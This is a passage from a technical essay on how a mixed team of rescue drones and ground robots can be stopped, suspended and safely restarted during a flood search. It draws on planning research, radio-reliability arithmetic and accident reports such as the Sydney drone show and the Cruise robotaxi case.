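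Two dangers may also require opposite responses. If the helicopter arrives while the headwind is at its worst, "return" is impossible and "hover" is forbidden, so the drone must land. The robots therefore need an order of priorities as well as a table. A workable order is to keep away from people and crewed aircraft first, then save the robot, then save the task, which the next section covers. For example, a drone should ditch in the river rather than land on a crowded roof if those are its only options.

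### Going around the danger instead

Some dangers are small enough for a robot to avoid without stopping. If a crane swings its arm across a street, a drone can fly round it and carry on searching. But the arm may move again before the drone gets past.

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone path planner from MIT that assumes the worst about each moving obstacle. The drone's sensors detect the obstacle and estimate its position and size. The planner then divides the next stretch of flight into short time slices. For each slice, it works out everywhere the obstacle could have reached by then at its maximum speed and treats all of that space as occupied. It then looks for a path that stays in the remaining free space throughout, and it repeats the process up to 56 times a second.

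Dividing the time into intervals keeps a planner from avoiding more space than necessary. A rescue boat that can move at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres of its present position after one second, and within 9 metres after three. A planner that avoided the 9-metre zone from the start would detour around water the boat can't yet have reached, or might find no path at all in a narrow street. The MIT planner avoids only the 3-metre zone during the first second.

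Kondo and colleagues prove that the planned path is free of collisions if the obstacles do not exceed their maximum speed, the errors in estimated position and size stay within a set margin, and the drone follows its path. In hardware tests, the drone completed twelve safe flights among moving obstacles, but the obstacles were slow. The planner allowed for 0.6 m/s, and the wheeled platform that served as the obstacle moved at about 0.5 m/s.

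The helicopter is too fast for the method to be useful. At 60 m/s, it could be anywhere within 180 metres after three seconds, and a planner that treats all that space as occupied soon has no free space left for a path. Detecting an obstacle late causes a similar problem. In one flight, the software first recognised an obstacle as moving only 1.2 seconds before it came closest. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of the attempts to find a new path failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. In simulations where the drone relied on its own sensors, late detection was the main cause of collisions.

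When the software can't find a new path, the drone continues on the old one and hovers when that runs out. Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that this hover isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the proof covers the drone only until the end of its current plan, and an obstacle may later move into the place where it is hovering. A planner designed to avoid stopping therefore still needs a safe state.

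Flying around a danger therefore makes sense when the danger is in one place, moves slowly and is detected early, and when the drone has enough charge for the detour. It doesn't help with wind, which affects the whole area, or with a failing motor, which is on the drone itself. It should also never replace a stop that a person has ordered. If an incident commander clears the airspace for a helicopter, the drone should leave that airspace rather than fly around the helicopter.

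### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while the order is on its way, and then it has to brake. The stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking).

A flood drone flying at 15 m/s with a braking rate of 5 m/s² travels 22.5 metres after it starts braking. The distance it travels before then depends on the delay in the radio and the software. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 3 metres, for a total of 25.5 metres, while a delay of 4 seconds adds 60 metres, for a total of 82.5 metres. With the 4-second delay, better brakes could shorten the total by at most 22.5 metres, so the delay is a bigger problem than the braking rate.

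Wind changes both terms, because the danger to people nearby depends on the drone's speed over the ground. With the 10 m/s wind behind it, the drone moves at 25 m/s. If it still brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 67.5 metres to stop after a short delay and 162.5 metres after a long one. A supervisor who has practised stops only on calm days could easily misjudge the stopping distance by a whole street.

People add delay as well. At Docklands, the pilot's first order to hold position did nothing because no drones were selected. The second order, five seconds later, worked. A flood drone covers 75 metres in five seconds. A whole-team interrupt should therefore apply to every robot by default, and the supervisor should have to select only the robots that will keep running.

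### Getting the order to all eight robots

The simplest method is a *broadcast*, one message sent to all the robots at once. If each of the eight robots independently has a 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that all eight receive it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About one time in three, at least one robot misses the message and continues as before.

Sending the message again seems to solve this. Whether it does depends on why messages go missing.

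| Broadcasts sent | All eight hear at least one, if each loss is separate | The same, if interference hits all robots together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 95% |
| 2 | 98% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% |

The middle column is for losses with separate causes, such as a tree in front of one drone or a wall in front of another. The right-hand column is for strong interference that covers the whole site 5% of the time and lasts longer than the repeats, so a broadcast reaches either every drone or none. If the interference lasts 10 seconds, three messages sent within one second of it are all lost. Spreading the repeats over a longer period would eventually get a message through, but a drone flies 150 metres in those 10 seconds. A second radio on a different frequency is a better remedy, provided the interference does not affect it too. Real losses are a mixture of the two kinds, so a calculation that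 treats every loss as separate will overestimate how much repeats help.

A *relay* helps robots that are out of reach. Suppose a ground robot behind a concrete wall receives only half of the supervisor's messages directly, and a drone overhead receives 95% of them and passes them on with the same success rate. The ground robot then misses an order only if both routes fail, so it receives about 95% of orders. But if the drone lands as soon as it receives a stop order, the ground robot loses the relay while it still needs it. The relay drone should land last, after the ground robots have confirmed that they have stopped.

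If the robots' confirmations also get through 95% of the time, the supervisor hears back from a given robot about 90% of the time. Roughly half of the silent robots have stopped, but their confirmations were lost. The supervisor can't tell which ones, so the display should show every silent robot as still moving.

All these methods fail if a robot receives no messages. To detect this, the base sends a short message, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals. If a robot misses several in a row, it treats the link as lost and acts without waiting for an order. Allowing more missed heartbeats reduces false alarms but delays the robot's response. The table below assumes one heartbeat per second, still air and an independent 5% chance of losing each message.

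| Heartbeats missed before the robot reacts | Distance covered since the last one it heard, including braking | False alarms among eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5 m | about 68 an hour |
| 3 | 67.5 m | about 3 an hour |
| 4 | 82.5 m | about one every 6 hours |

With a limit of two, some robot would stop unnecessarily about once a minute. False alarms are rare with a limit of four, but the delay is then the 4 seconds calculated earlier. More frequent heartbeats would improve both columns until they crowded the radio channel. Each heartbeat should also carry the current order, "continue" or "stop". Otherwise, a robot that missed the single stop message but received the next heartbeat would keep operating. The part of the robot that receives the order should work independently of the software it may have to stop.

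### What a robot does when nobody can reach it

Each robot must carry instructions for a lost link on board before it loses contact. Australia's aviation regulator made such a failsafe a condition of its approval for the Docklands show. A flood drone could sensibly hover for perhaps ten seconds in case contact returns, then check whether it has enough charge to fly home against the wind. If it doesn't, it would go to the best landing place it can reach.

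Interference can cut off all six drones at once, and they then all start for home together. Separate heights keep them apart on the way. The flood team could assign each drone its own height (40, 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 metres) and its own landing place, some distance from the others. The gaps have to allow for errors in position. ATSB puts the error of uncorrected satellite positioning at several metres. If two drones are each 3 metres off in height, towards each other, a 10-metre gap shrinks to 4 metres, which is enough, but a 5-metre gap would disappear.

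The drone with the farthest to fly should probably get the lowest height that clears the buildings, because the headwind is likely to be weaker there. At Docklands, the crew measured a wind of about 7 m/s on the ground 13 minutes before launch, and the drones met more than twice that once they were in the air.

A preset response can also go out of date. A drone that climbs to 90 metres on its way home may be safe until the helicopter arrives. Before then, the supervisor should send all the drones a new lost-link instruction, such as to land at an assigned spot without climbing, while they can still receive it. A drone that is already out of contact can't receive the new instruction, so the supervisor has to tell the aircrew its likely position and height, and the helicopter may have to wait.

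### The Sydney drone show

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off for a light show over Cockle Bay in Sydney, and 89 of them came down. ATSB (2026) classes the accident as a collision with terrain and a data-link occurrence, and records no injuries. In late May the ATSB was still collecting evidence, with a report due in the last quarter of the year, so the causes below come from the operator, Skymagic, which has an interest in how they are presented.

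Skymagic blamed an unexpected change in the radio environment after take-off. The change left some drones without a reliable position estimate, and they began what the company described to LBC (2026) as "failsafe landing procedures". The pilots then ordered the whole fleet to hover while they assessed the problem. Afterwards they sent the unaffected drones home, according to the company's statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. A spectator's account in Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* is consistent with this, describing drones that froze for several minutes before they tried to return.

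If that account is right, the order to hold worked for about nine drones in ten. The same order had failed at Docklands because the motors could not overcome the wind. In Sydney the problem was the radio environment, and hovering gave the crew time to think. The two shows don't settle whether a swarm should hover in an emergency, but they suggest that the crew needs to know what is wrong before ordering a hold, or at least needs a second order ready in case the first makes things worse.

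The 89 drones that tried to land are harder to judge. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk, but Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* includes a bridge among the places where the six came down. Skymagic said that no drone left the safety boundary, and the organisers said that, as far as they knew, none landed outside the exclusion zone. A harbour worker told Australia's ABC that drones crashed onto the wharf within metres of workers. All of these statements can be true if the workers were inside the zone, but that would raise the question of why they were there. It is also unclear whether the drones landed under control or dropped. The ATSB's report may settle both points.

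A controlled landing on the spot makes sense as a safe state in a dense swarm, even over water, where it destroys the drone. A drone that no longer knows its position to within a metre can't fly home through hundreds of others or hover among them for long without hitting one. Going straight down gets it out of the way, and the organisers had cleared the space below. Skymagic probably had good reason to choose these settings, but they would be wrong for a rescue. The flood team has six drones spread over 24 cells, with people and boats underneath. A drone there that is unsure of its position has plenty of room around it, so it should hold its place by camera and wait for another drone to guide it down, as the SESAME project's drones did in the staged attack.

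The word "interference" also covers two failures. A drone that loses the supervisor's orders can still fly home by itself if it has its position, but one that has lost its position can't, even if it still receives orders. The drones at Docklands received both their orders and the corrections to their satellite positions over one local network, so a single fault in such a system could cut off both. Whether Skymagic's drones shared this weakness is not public. A rescue service can test its own drones for it by switching off the base's radio during a practice flight over an empty field and watching what they do.

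### The Cruise robotaxi

Mejias and Roberts point out that an aircraft can't pull over to the side of the road when something fails. For a car, pulling over can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped, then started moving again to get out of the traffic while she was underneath it.

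California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found that the taxi had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (about 11 km/h). In its recall report to the federal road-safety regulator that November, Cruise traced the decision to its collision-detection software, which had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so pulled the car over. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

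Pulling over is a good response to a scraped door, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The taxi in effect had two safe states, staying stopped and pulling over, and it wrongly left the first for the second. It relied on a classification made just after an impact, when a person may be too low or too close for the sensors to detect.

If dragging a trapped person is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, then by the threshold from the previous section, the car should stay still whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Right after an unexplained impact, no software should estimate that chance at below 1%, so the car should wait until a person has looked underneath.

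The flood team's ground robots need the same exception. They are preset to withdraw when a wall collapses, which keeps the doorway clear. But if a robot has just hit something, or something has hit it, there may be a person against its wheels or under the rubble it is about to push. It should freeze, tell the supervisor and move only after someone has checked the camera picture. If the water is rising, the service may lose the robot. Blocking the doorway is more serious if a crew is inside, and in that case a firefighter at the door can judge better than the robot whether it can move.

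## Suspending the mission so that it can be continued

Stopping all eight robots, whether they hover, park or land, makes the people around them safer but does not yet suspend the mission. Suppose the commander orders a whole-team stop 15 minutes into the flood search, while five drones are searching and the sixth is relaying radio messages for a ground robot inside a concrete house. If a drone takes six minutes to search a cell, ignoring flights between cells, each of the five has finished two cells and half of a third.

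Stopping the motors leaves several problems unresolved. Five cells are half searched. The ground robot depends on a relay it is about to lose. One drone has reserved the 60-metre height band and the only flat roof nearby, and no other drone can use either until the software releases them.

If the software keeps no record of the search, the team has to repeat 75 drone-minutes of searching, or 15 if the software records only the finished cells. Marking the half-searched cells as done is worse, because the team then never searches an area the size of two and a half cells, about a tenth of the district, and the map doesn't show the gap.

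### Goals, plans and clean-up

Harland, Morley and colleagues worked out how software can suspend a task without leaving such loose ends (*Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, 2015). A *BDI agent* is a program built on beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are the facts it has stored about the world. In practice, programmers replace desires with goals (states of the world to bring about) and intentions with plans (steps for reaching a goal).

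Goals and plans form a tree. A goal can be achieved through any one of its plans, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals are achieved. In the flood, the goal of searching a house might have two plans, sending a ground robot through the front door or flying a drone past the upstairs windows. The ground-robot plan has two subgoals that the robot pursues at the same time, exploring the rooms and keeping the radio link open. If the front wall falls, the software aborts this plan but not necessarily the goal, because the drone can still look through the windows.

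The crudest way to end a task is to *drop* it, so that the software stops work without the clean-up that an abort includes. Harland and colleagues accept dropping a goal when it has succeeded, no longer matters or must give way to an emergency. Otherwise they generally prefer an abort. Suspending a task may also require clean-up, and resuming it may require preparation.

They therefore let the programmer attach three small programs to each plan: an abort method, a suspend method and a resume method. Of the six existing agent languages they compared, three could suspend and resume a goal, but none let the programmer attach clean-up code to the suspension.

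Clean-up rarely means undoing what the agent has done, which is often impossible. Their example is a software assistant that helps an office worker, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. The assistant has asked her manager to clear the paper for publication and is waiting for an answer. When Alice puts the paper on hold, the suspend method withdraws the request, because her company allows clearance only for work in progress. The resume method resends the request. If Alice gives up on the paper, the assistant also cancels the paper number it had reserved.

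The relay drone needs the same three methods. Its suspend method warns the ground robot and waits until that robot has stopped somewhere safe. Its resume method restores the link and notifies the ground robot. Its abort method permanently releases the ground robot so that the software can look for another relay.

### Why the order matters

To suspend a task, the software first changes the tag on the task and everything below it in the tree from *active* to *inactive*, so that nothing starts a new step. It then works down from the top again, running each plan's suspend method and tagging the plan *suspended*. By default, a plan without a suspend method saves its current state, starts no new step, suspends its subgoals and lets any action in progress finish.

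A supervisor's display should distinguish drones tagged "inactive" from those tagged "suspended". An inactive drone may still hold a landing place or have a ground robot depending on it. By the time a drone is tagged "suspended", the software has dealt with both issues.

The parent's suspend method runs before its children's because it can determine what happens to the children. It might abort a subgoal that is quick to redo, let another finish because it is short and uses nothing anyone else needs, and suspend the rest. If the children's methods ran first, each child would do its own clean-up, even where the parent's method would have made that unnecessary.

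In the flooded house, the relay drone has to land last. The plan above both subgoals can ensure this by sending the ground robot back to the doorway and waiting for confirmation before letting the drone land.

An abort also starts from the top, but each parent waits for its children to finish cleaning up before it does the same, because a parent's clean-up often releases something the children are still using. For example, if the house-search plan marked the doorway as free before the ground robot had backed out, a boat crew on its way in could run into the robot.

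An abort can also arrive while a task is suspended. In Alice's case, the abort method withdraws a request that the suspend method has already withdrawn. This is harmless in an office, but releasing something twice could do harm in the air. Suppose a suspended drone has released its 60-metre height band and another drone has taken it. If the first drone's abort method releases the band again, the software may list it as free while the second drone is still in it. The abort method should release only what the saved record shows the drone still holds.

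### From an office to a flood

Harland and colleagues demonstrated this design with a prototype of about 1,100 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language. The prototype ran Alice's story and five variations on it, without a robot. The researchers left proofs of the method's properties to future work.

Even the demonstration contains an error. According to the printed run, the assistant cancels the paper's number when Alice only suspends the work, although the design reserves this for an abort. After the resumption, it waits for her manager's answer without resending the request, although the design described elsewhere in the article requires this. The error may be in the write-up rather than the program, but it is the kind of mistake that suspend and resume methods are meant to prevent. In a flood mission, the equivalent would be a ground robot waiting in a hallway for a relay that nobody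 has sent back.

The design also covers only goals that end once a certain state is reached, such as submitting a paper. It leaves out goals that keep something true, such as keeping a radio link open. A programmer who applies the method to the relay drone therefore has to work out some details that the design doesn't cover. For example, "inactive" has to mean that the drone starts nothing new but keeps its radio on. Otherwise, the link would fail before the suspend method could use it.

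Harland and colleagues also assume that clean-up always finishes and never fails, which they admit is unrealistic. Suppose the relay drone detects the helicopter 80 seconds before it arrives. The ground robot needs 40 seconds to back up 20 metres at 0.5 m/s, and the drone then needs 20 seconds to descend from 60 metres at 3 m/s. That leaves 20 seconds. But if the ground robot's wheels jam in the mud, it never sends its confirmation, and a drone that keeps waiting for it will still be in the air when the helicopter arrives.

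The suspend method needs a deadline because delaying to save the task is acceptable only while the delay endangers nobody. With a 10-second margin, the drone must start descending within 50 seconds of the warning, whether or not the ground robot has confirmed. If it has not, the software records the ground robot as out of contact, and the robot follows its stored instruction for a lost link.

Somebody also has to write all these methods and anticipate every point where a stop might come. Has, Groza and Pomarlan (2024), in *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots*, describe a simulated robot that plans its own clean-up. After an abort command, the software reads the state of the kitchen and searches for a series of actions that leaves every object safe, such as putting perishable food in the fridge. They tested it on two interrupted jobs, moving a bowl and cutting an onion.

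A flood team could define a safe end in the same way, as a state in which the doorway is clear, no ground robot is waiting for a relay, and no landed drone holds a height band. This could cover stops that no programmer foresaw. However, it suits an abort better than a suspension, because the planner's goal is a tidy kitchen, which does not require leaving things where the cook could carry on.

### Robots as tokens on a plan

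Alice's assistant is a single program, but a rescue service has to suspend a whole team's plan, and often only part of that plan. *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans* (Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to do this for small robotic boats that take measurements in lakes and rivers. One or a few operators supervise 5 to 25 boats and sometimes have to move them out of the way of a crewed boat that the robots may not detect.

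They draw the team's plan as a *Petri net*. Its *places* stand for the stages of the plan, and its *transitions* are the events that lead from one stage to the next. *Tokens* in the places mark the plan's progress. They use a coloured Petri net, in which a token can carry the identity of a particular robot, so a single diagram works for a team of any size.

An interrupt is a detour in this diagram. In the flood search it would work like this:

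1. Five tokens, one for each searching drone, sit in the place "searching".
2. The supervisor triggers the interrupt, which puts an extra token in a special interrupt place.
3. This allows a transition to move the drones' tokens into a smaller plan, such as "land on a prepared roof and wait". While they are there, the main plan can't advance to "cell finished".
4. When the supervisor ends the interrupt, the tokens return to "searching" and the drones continue with the cells they had before.

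A whole-team interrupt moves every token in the place, while a single-robot interrupt moves only the tokens of the robots the supervisor selects, and the other robots carry on. The plan can also account for each robot's role. If a robot with a minor role stops, the others can ignore it, but if two robots depend on each other and one stops, its partner can go into a holding pattern. The flood team's ground robot needs to hold in this way whenever a single-robot interrupt stops its relay.

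The designer has to decide in advance where each detour starts and ends, and can easily leave a gap. In the boats' plan, the whole-team alarm starts from only one place, the stage where boats travel to their measuring points. A boat that has gone for a new battery has its token in the recharging plan, so the alarm as drawn would not reach it. The designer can add an alarm to any place, and a rescue service should check that every place has one.

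Resuming the plan can also cause problems. In the planning language that Farinelli and colleagues use, when a token enters a place, the commands attached to that place are sent. This is useful for a boat that has to set off again. But if a drone stops just after dropping a life jacket and its token returns to "drop life jacket", the drone receives the order again. In that case, the detour should end at a later place, which the design allows.

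A token also shows which stage a robot has reached, but not how much of that stage is complete. This hardly matters for a boat that takes one measurement at each location, because it loses at most part of a journey when it stops. But a drone that stops halfway through a cell needs a separate record of the ground it has covered.

### What the boat simulations found

Farinelli and colleagues compared their interrupts with the usual procedure, in which the operator aborts the plan, deals with the problem and starts a new plan for the remaining locations. They simulated teams of 3 or 5 boats and ran each setting 10 times. In the first set of tests, boats ran low on charge and had to leave for a new battery, which took 10 or 20 seconds to fit. The results cover 20 or 30 locations, although the test description lists 10 and 20.

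| Boats | Locations | Battery change | Less mission time | Fewer operator actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 s | 6% | 73% |
| 5 | 20 | 10 s | 23% | 68% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 s | 26% | 72% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 s | 27% | 64% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 s | 26% | 69% |
| 5 | 30 | 10 s | 21% | 75% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 s | 48% | 80% |
| 5 | 30 | 20 s | 27% | 75% |

The abstract gives the best figures, up to 48% less time and up to 80% fewer actions, both from the same setting. Across all eight settings, the average reduction is about 26% in time and 72% in actions.

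The time saving depends heavily on the procedure Farinelli and colleagues chose for comparison, in which all the other boats sat idle whenever one went for a new battery. They point out that the operator could instead have immediately started a new plan for the remaining boats, which would have shortened the mission but required many more operator actions. Compared with that approach, the interrupts would probably have saved less time but even more actions.

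The saving in actions comes mostly from not having to re-enter the remaining locations after every restart. A simpler program that remembered the list would probably have achieved much of this saving. Still, the interrupts do provide a way to keep the list, which existing procedures may well lack.

In the second set of tests, one or three alarms stopped the whole team. The operator needed 16% to 68% fewer actions with the interrupts, but the difference in mission time was not statistically significant. This makes sense because all the boats have to stop for an alarm under either procedure. The simulation also counted the operator's clicks but not the time they took. If a flood supervisor needs two seconds to re-enter each of 24 cells, the task takes 48 seconds, and six drones hovering for that long use almost five drone-minutes of battery.

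The boats with interrupts needed up to two more battery changes per mission than the others, 12 compared with 10. Farinelli and colleagues attribute this to the boats spending less time idle and so travelling more. But the locations to visit were the same under both procedures. The interrupts may also have increased battery use by keeping each boat's old list of locations, while every restart let the software reassign the remaining ones. If so, returning exactly to the old plan uses more battery power, and the extra use probably grows with the length of the pause.

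The simulated operator always triggered the right interrupt for the right boat at once, because the tests were about the mechanism and not the person using it. They therefore leave out mistakes like that of the pilot at Docklands, whose first order failed because no drones were selected. *Interacting with team oriented plans in multi-robot systems* (Farinelli, 2017) reports later experiments with real robotic boats, which support the claim that the mechanism works outside a simulator. However, a drone uses battery charge to stay in the air while its operator thinks, whereas a boat can drift.

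### What to save in the flood search

A token's place and a plan's saved state are only part of what another drone, or the same drone half an hour later, would need to continue the work. When the commander stops the flood search, the software should save:

- the reason for the stop, the time, who ordered it and which robots it covers
- each robot's position, safe state, remaining charge and last contact
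- the status of every cell and, for a half-searched one, the track and height the drone flew, because "50% done" does not show which half
- the stage of the plan that each robot had reached and the stage it should return to, with any step it must not repeat, such as dropping a life jacket
- who depends on whom, such as the ground robot on its relay or a boat crew on pictures of a stairwell
- the height bands, landing places and radio channels that each robot still holds, and those it has released
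- any clean-up that failed, such as a confirmation that never came
- sightings and pictures that have not yet reached the base
- the conditions under which someone should look at the task again, and those it needs in order to continue

The last item contains two conditions. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) attaches a *reconsideration condition* to each suspended task, such as "the helicopter has left". When this condition becomes true, the software reviews the task and may resume it, abort it or keep it suspended. Plans can also have an *in-condition*, which must stay true the whole time, such as "the water in the hallway is below 30 centimetres". If the water rises above that level during the pause, the software aborts the plan and may look for another way to search the house.

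Thangarajah and colleagues also suggest noting how long the suspension will probably last. In the flood, this helps the supervisor decide whether a drone should keep its landing place or give it up. If a plan has not started, the software can drop it and keep only the goal. For example, a drone that was about to leave for its next cell only needs to save the cell's place on the list.

The software should save the record throughout the mission, since a failing motor or a lost link leaves no time to do it at the end. A drone that saves its track every 10 seconds loses at most 150 metres of it at full speed. The base also needs a copy, because a record kept only on board would have sunk with the drones at Docklands. The track and the status of each cell take up little space and can go out with the drone's regular messages. Pictures are much larger, so the drone should first send those that may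 show a person.

### Long actions and reactive rules

Harland and colleagues let any action in progress finish before the plan stops. This works for short actions, such as sending a request to a manager. But if "fly to cell 20" is a single action and the cell is 4.5 km away, a drone could keep flying for five minutes after the order to suspend. Its safety system can still stop it in the air, but the plan would then list the flight as under way while the drone hovers.

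Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* that most BDI languages either freeze the whole agent until an action ends or leave the programmer to track the action's progress. They propose giving each action its own conditions for success, failure and abort, which the agent would check while the action runs. An order to suspend could then end the flight partway, and the plan would show that it had ended. Their position paper sets out a research programme, not a working system. Until such a language is available, a programmer can divide the flight into 150-metre legs, each taking 10 seconds in still air.

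A second line of work concerns rules that respond to events, such as "if the camera shows a person, circle and report". In most BDI languages, these rules are separate from the goals they serve, so software that suspends a task cannot identify the rules that belong to it. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, place each rule inside the plan for a goal, so that it applies only while the agent pursues that goal. They tested this on software agents that negotiate contracts, with one agent inviting bids from eleven others. Their version ran faster than the ordinary one, though they caution that this may be specific to the test.

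They do not discuss suspended goals, but their structure would make it simple to switch off a task's rules along with the task. A drone waiting on a roof would then not take off to circle someone who walks past its camera. The same feature becomes dangerous if a programmer puts the low-battery rule inside the search plan. When the supervisor suspends the search, the drone hovers and its battery keeps draining, but the rule that would have sent it home is switched off. Bordini and colleagues mention a robot that returns to its charging station to keep its battery above a set level. In the flood team's software, maintaining that level should be a separate goal, and it should stay active when the supervisor suspends the search.

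## Deciding to resume and restarting the team

The saved record shows the flood team where it left off, but not whether it should carry on. When the helicopter has gone, the rescue service has six things to do before all eight robots are back at work:

1. Confirm that the danger has passed and that no new one has appeared.
2. Check each robot.
3. Update the maps, positions and plans stored on the robots.
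4. Ask whether each task is still possible and still wanted.
5. Get permission.
6. Restart the robots in stages.

Some of this can happen during the pause. A drone on a roof can test its battery and sensors while the helicopter is still overhead, and the supervisor can mark off the cells that boat crews have searched in the meantime.

### From the all-clear to permission

A robot may be stopped because of more than one danger. If the gusts rose while the helicopter was at work, the helicopter's departure removes only one of two reasons to stay down. The software should therefore record each stop separately and keep the robot stopped until all of them have ended. Factory maintenance crews do this with padlocks. Each worker locks the power switch, and the machine can't start until the last worker has removed their lock.

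The decision to resume also has to be based on conditions where the robot will work. In November 2020 a British police officer lost control of a drone when the wind at 400 feet (about 120 metres) exceeded both the forecast and the drone's limit. The drone drifted out of sight, lost contact and hit the balcony of a house, according to DroneDJ's *Did this police drone crash help DJI improve the M300?* (2022). The flood team could have the same accident even if the wind were calm at its base.

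Checks from the start of a shift may not be enough for a restart. In June 2026 a police drone weighing more than 7 kg fell from about 380 feet onto a street in Nottinghamshire because one of its folding arms had come loose. UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026) reports that the pilot had set up the arms when he came on duty, but nobody checked the locks again before that flight. The drone warned the pilot to land and check the arms, and nine seconds later it reported a propulsion fault. Nobody can tighten an arm on a flood drone waiting on a roof. Its own tests are probably enough if it landed gently, but after a hard landing it should stay there until a crew can collect it.

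Some faults appear only when the motors are running. In March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 climbed out of its permitted area over Durham, England. Its motors cut out and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the zone the operator had kept clear. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to false position and height estimates. A test on the ground might have missed the fault, so a flood drone should hover low for a few seconds and compare its estimated position with the known position of the roof before it flies off.

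A task can also become impossible during a pause, even if the original danger has gone. A drone that landed beside its half-searched cell after 15 minutes of flight has 15 minutes of charge left and needs 3 minutes to finish the cell. If the cell is 4.5 km from base and the headwind is a steady 9 m/s, the flight home takes 12.5 minutes, so the drone would run out of charge half a minute before reaching base. It should go home for a new battery first, even though the gusts have eased enough for it to fly.

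Restarting the team should require approval from more people than stopping it. The supervisor and the incident commander can each order a stop alone, because a needless stop usually does little harm. Restarting the whole team should require both to approve, because the supervisor may not know that a second helicopter is coming, and the commander may not know that a drone has a failing motor. If aircraft were the reason for the stop, whoever coordinates the airspace should also approve.

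### A reset must not start anything

Under ISO 13850, releasing the emergency-stop button only allows the machine to be restarted. Someone must then give a separate start command before anything moves. The person who releases the button may be at a control panel, unable to see a colleague inside the machine.

A robot team can break this rule by accident through its radio messages. If the supervisor clears the stop and the order in the heartbeat changes from "stop" to "continue", every robot that receives it starts moving. The heartbeat therefore needs a third value, such as "ready", which ends the stop without starting any robot. The supervisor then sends a start order that names the robots it applies to. A ground robot that comes back into radio range ten minutes later receives "ready" and waits for a start order.

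Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a supervisor may start an autonomous mobile machine remotely only with a direct or indirect view of its movement and working area, and only if its protective devices are working. A camera picture presumably counts as an indirect view, so a ground robot in a dark hallway could restart if its video is good enough. Read literally, the condition also covers remote stops, which would be a bad rule for a rescue team because losing the picture is a reason to stop a robot.

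### Separate limits for stopping and restarting

With a single gust limit, the drones stop when a reading rises above it and restart when a reading falls below it. Wind that hovers around the limit then stops and restarts the team repeatedly. Engineers usually prevent this by using two separate limits, a technique called *hysteresis*. A home thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C.

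The table compares two rules for the flood team over ten gust readings, taken five minutes apart. Both rules stop the drones when a reading is above 12 m/s. The first restarts them as soon as a reading is below 12 m/s, and the second restarts them only after two readings in a row below 9 m/s.

| Minute | Gust | One limit at 12 m/s | Restart after two readings below 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m/s | flying | flying |
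| 5 | 13 m/s | stopped | stopped |
| 10 | 11 m/s | flying | stopped |
| 15 | 12.5 m/s | stopped | stopped |
| 20 | 11 m/s | flying | stopped |
| 25 | 13 m/s | stopped | stopped |
| 30 | 10 m/s | flying | stopped |
| 35 | 8 m/s | flying | stopped |
| 40 | 8 m/s | flying | flying |
| 45 | 7 m/s | flying | flying |

The single limit causes three stops and 15 minutes of pause, while the stricter rule causes one stop and 35 minutes of pause. The single limit gives the drones more time to reach anyone waiting on a roof, but two of its flights last only five minutes, and restarting takes up some of that time. The next table shows how many of the 50 minutes covered by the readings are left for searching under each rule, including a compromise that restarts after one reading below 10.5.

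| Restart rule | Stops | Pause | Search time if a restart takes 1 minute | Search time if it takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 m/s | 3 | 15 min | 32 min | 20 min |
| Two readings below 9 m/s | 1 | 35 min | 14 min | 10 min |
| One reading below 10.5 m/s | 1 | 25 min | 24 min | 20 min |

If a restart takes five minutes, the compromise gives as much search time as the single limit, with two fewer launches into rough air. The compromise value is easy to pick after seeing the readings, but a rescue service would have to choose it beforehand from local wind records.

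The strict rule never gives more search time here, so the only reason to use it is to prevent accidents. The single limit restarted the drones at 11 m/s twice, and both times the next reading was above 12 m/s, so the drones were exposed to two more dangerous gusts than under the strict rule. Suppose, as before, that five minutes of needless pause for all six drones counts as a loss of 1 unit and an accident as a loss of 20. The strict rule loses 4 units through its extra 20 minutes of pause. The expected loss from the two extra exposures is 40 units times the chance of an accident in each, so the strict rule is better only if that chance is above 10%.

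If a drone has heard a voice from an attic and five minutes of pause does 10 units of harm, the extra pause does 40. No accident rate would then justify the strict rule. At minute 10, the supervisor can send one drone to the attic and leave the other five on their roofs, which gets most of the benefit of launching all six with about a sixth of the exposure. The stop limit should stay where it is, because it reflects what the drones can withstand, but the incident commander can reasonably lower or raise the restart limit as the need for the search changes.

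### The Orlando drone show

The flood team may load new plans onto its drones during a pause, and a drone that restarts with the wrong plan can hit another drone. A drone light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, went wrong in a similar way on 21 December 2024, though during a first launch rather than a restart.

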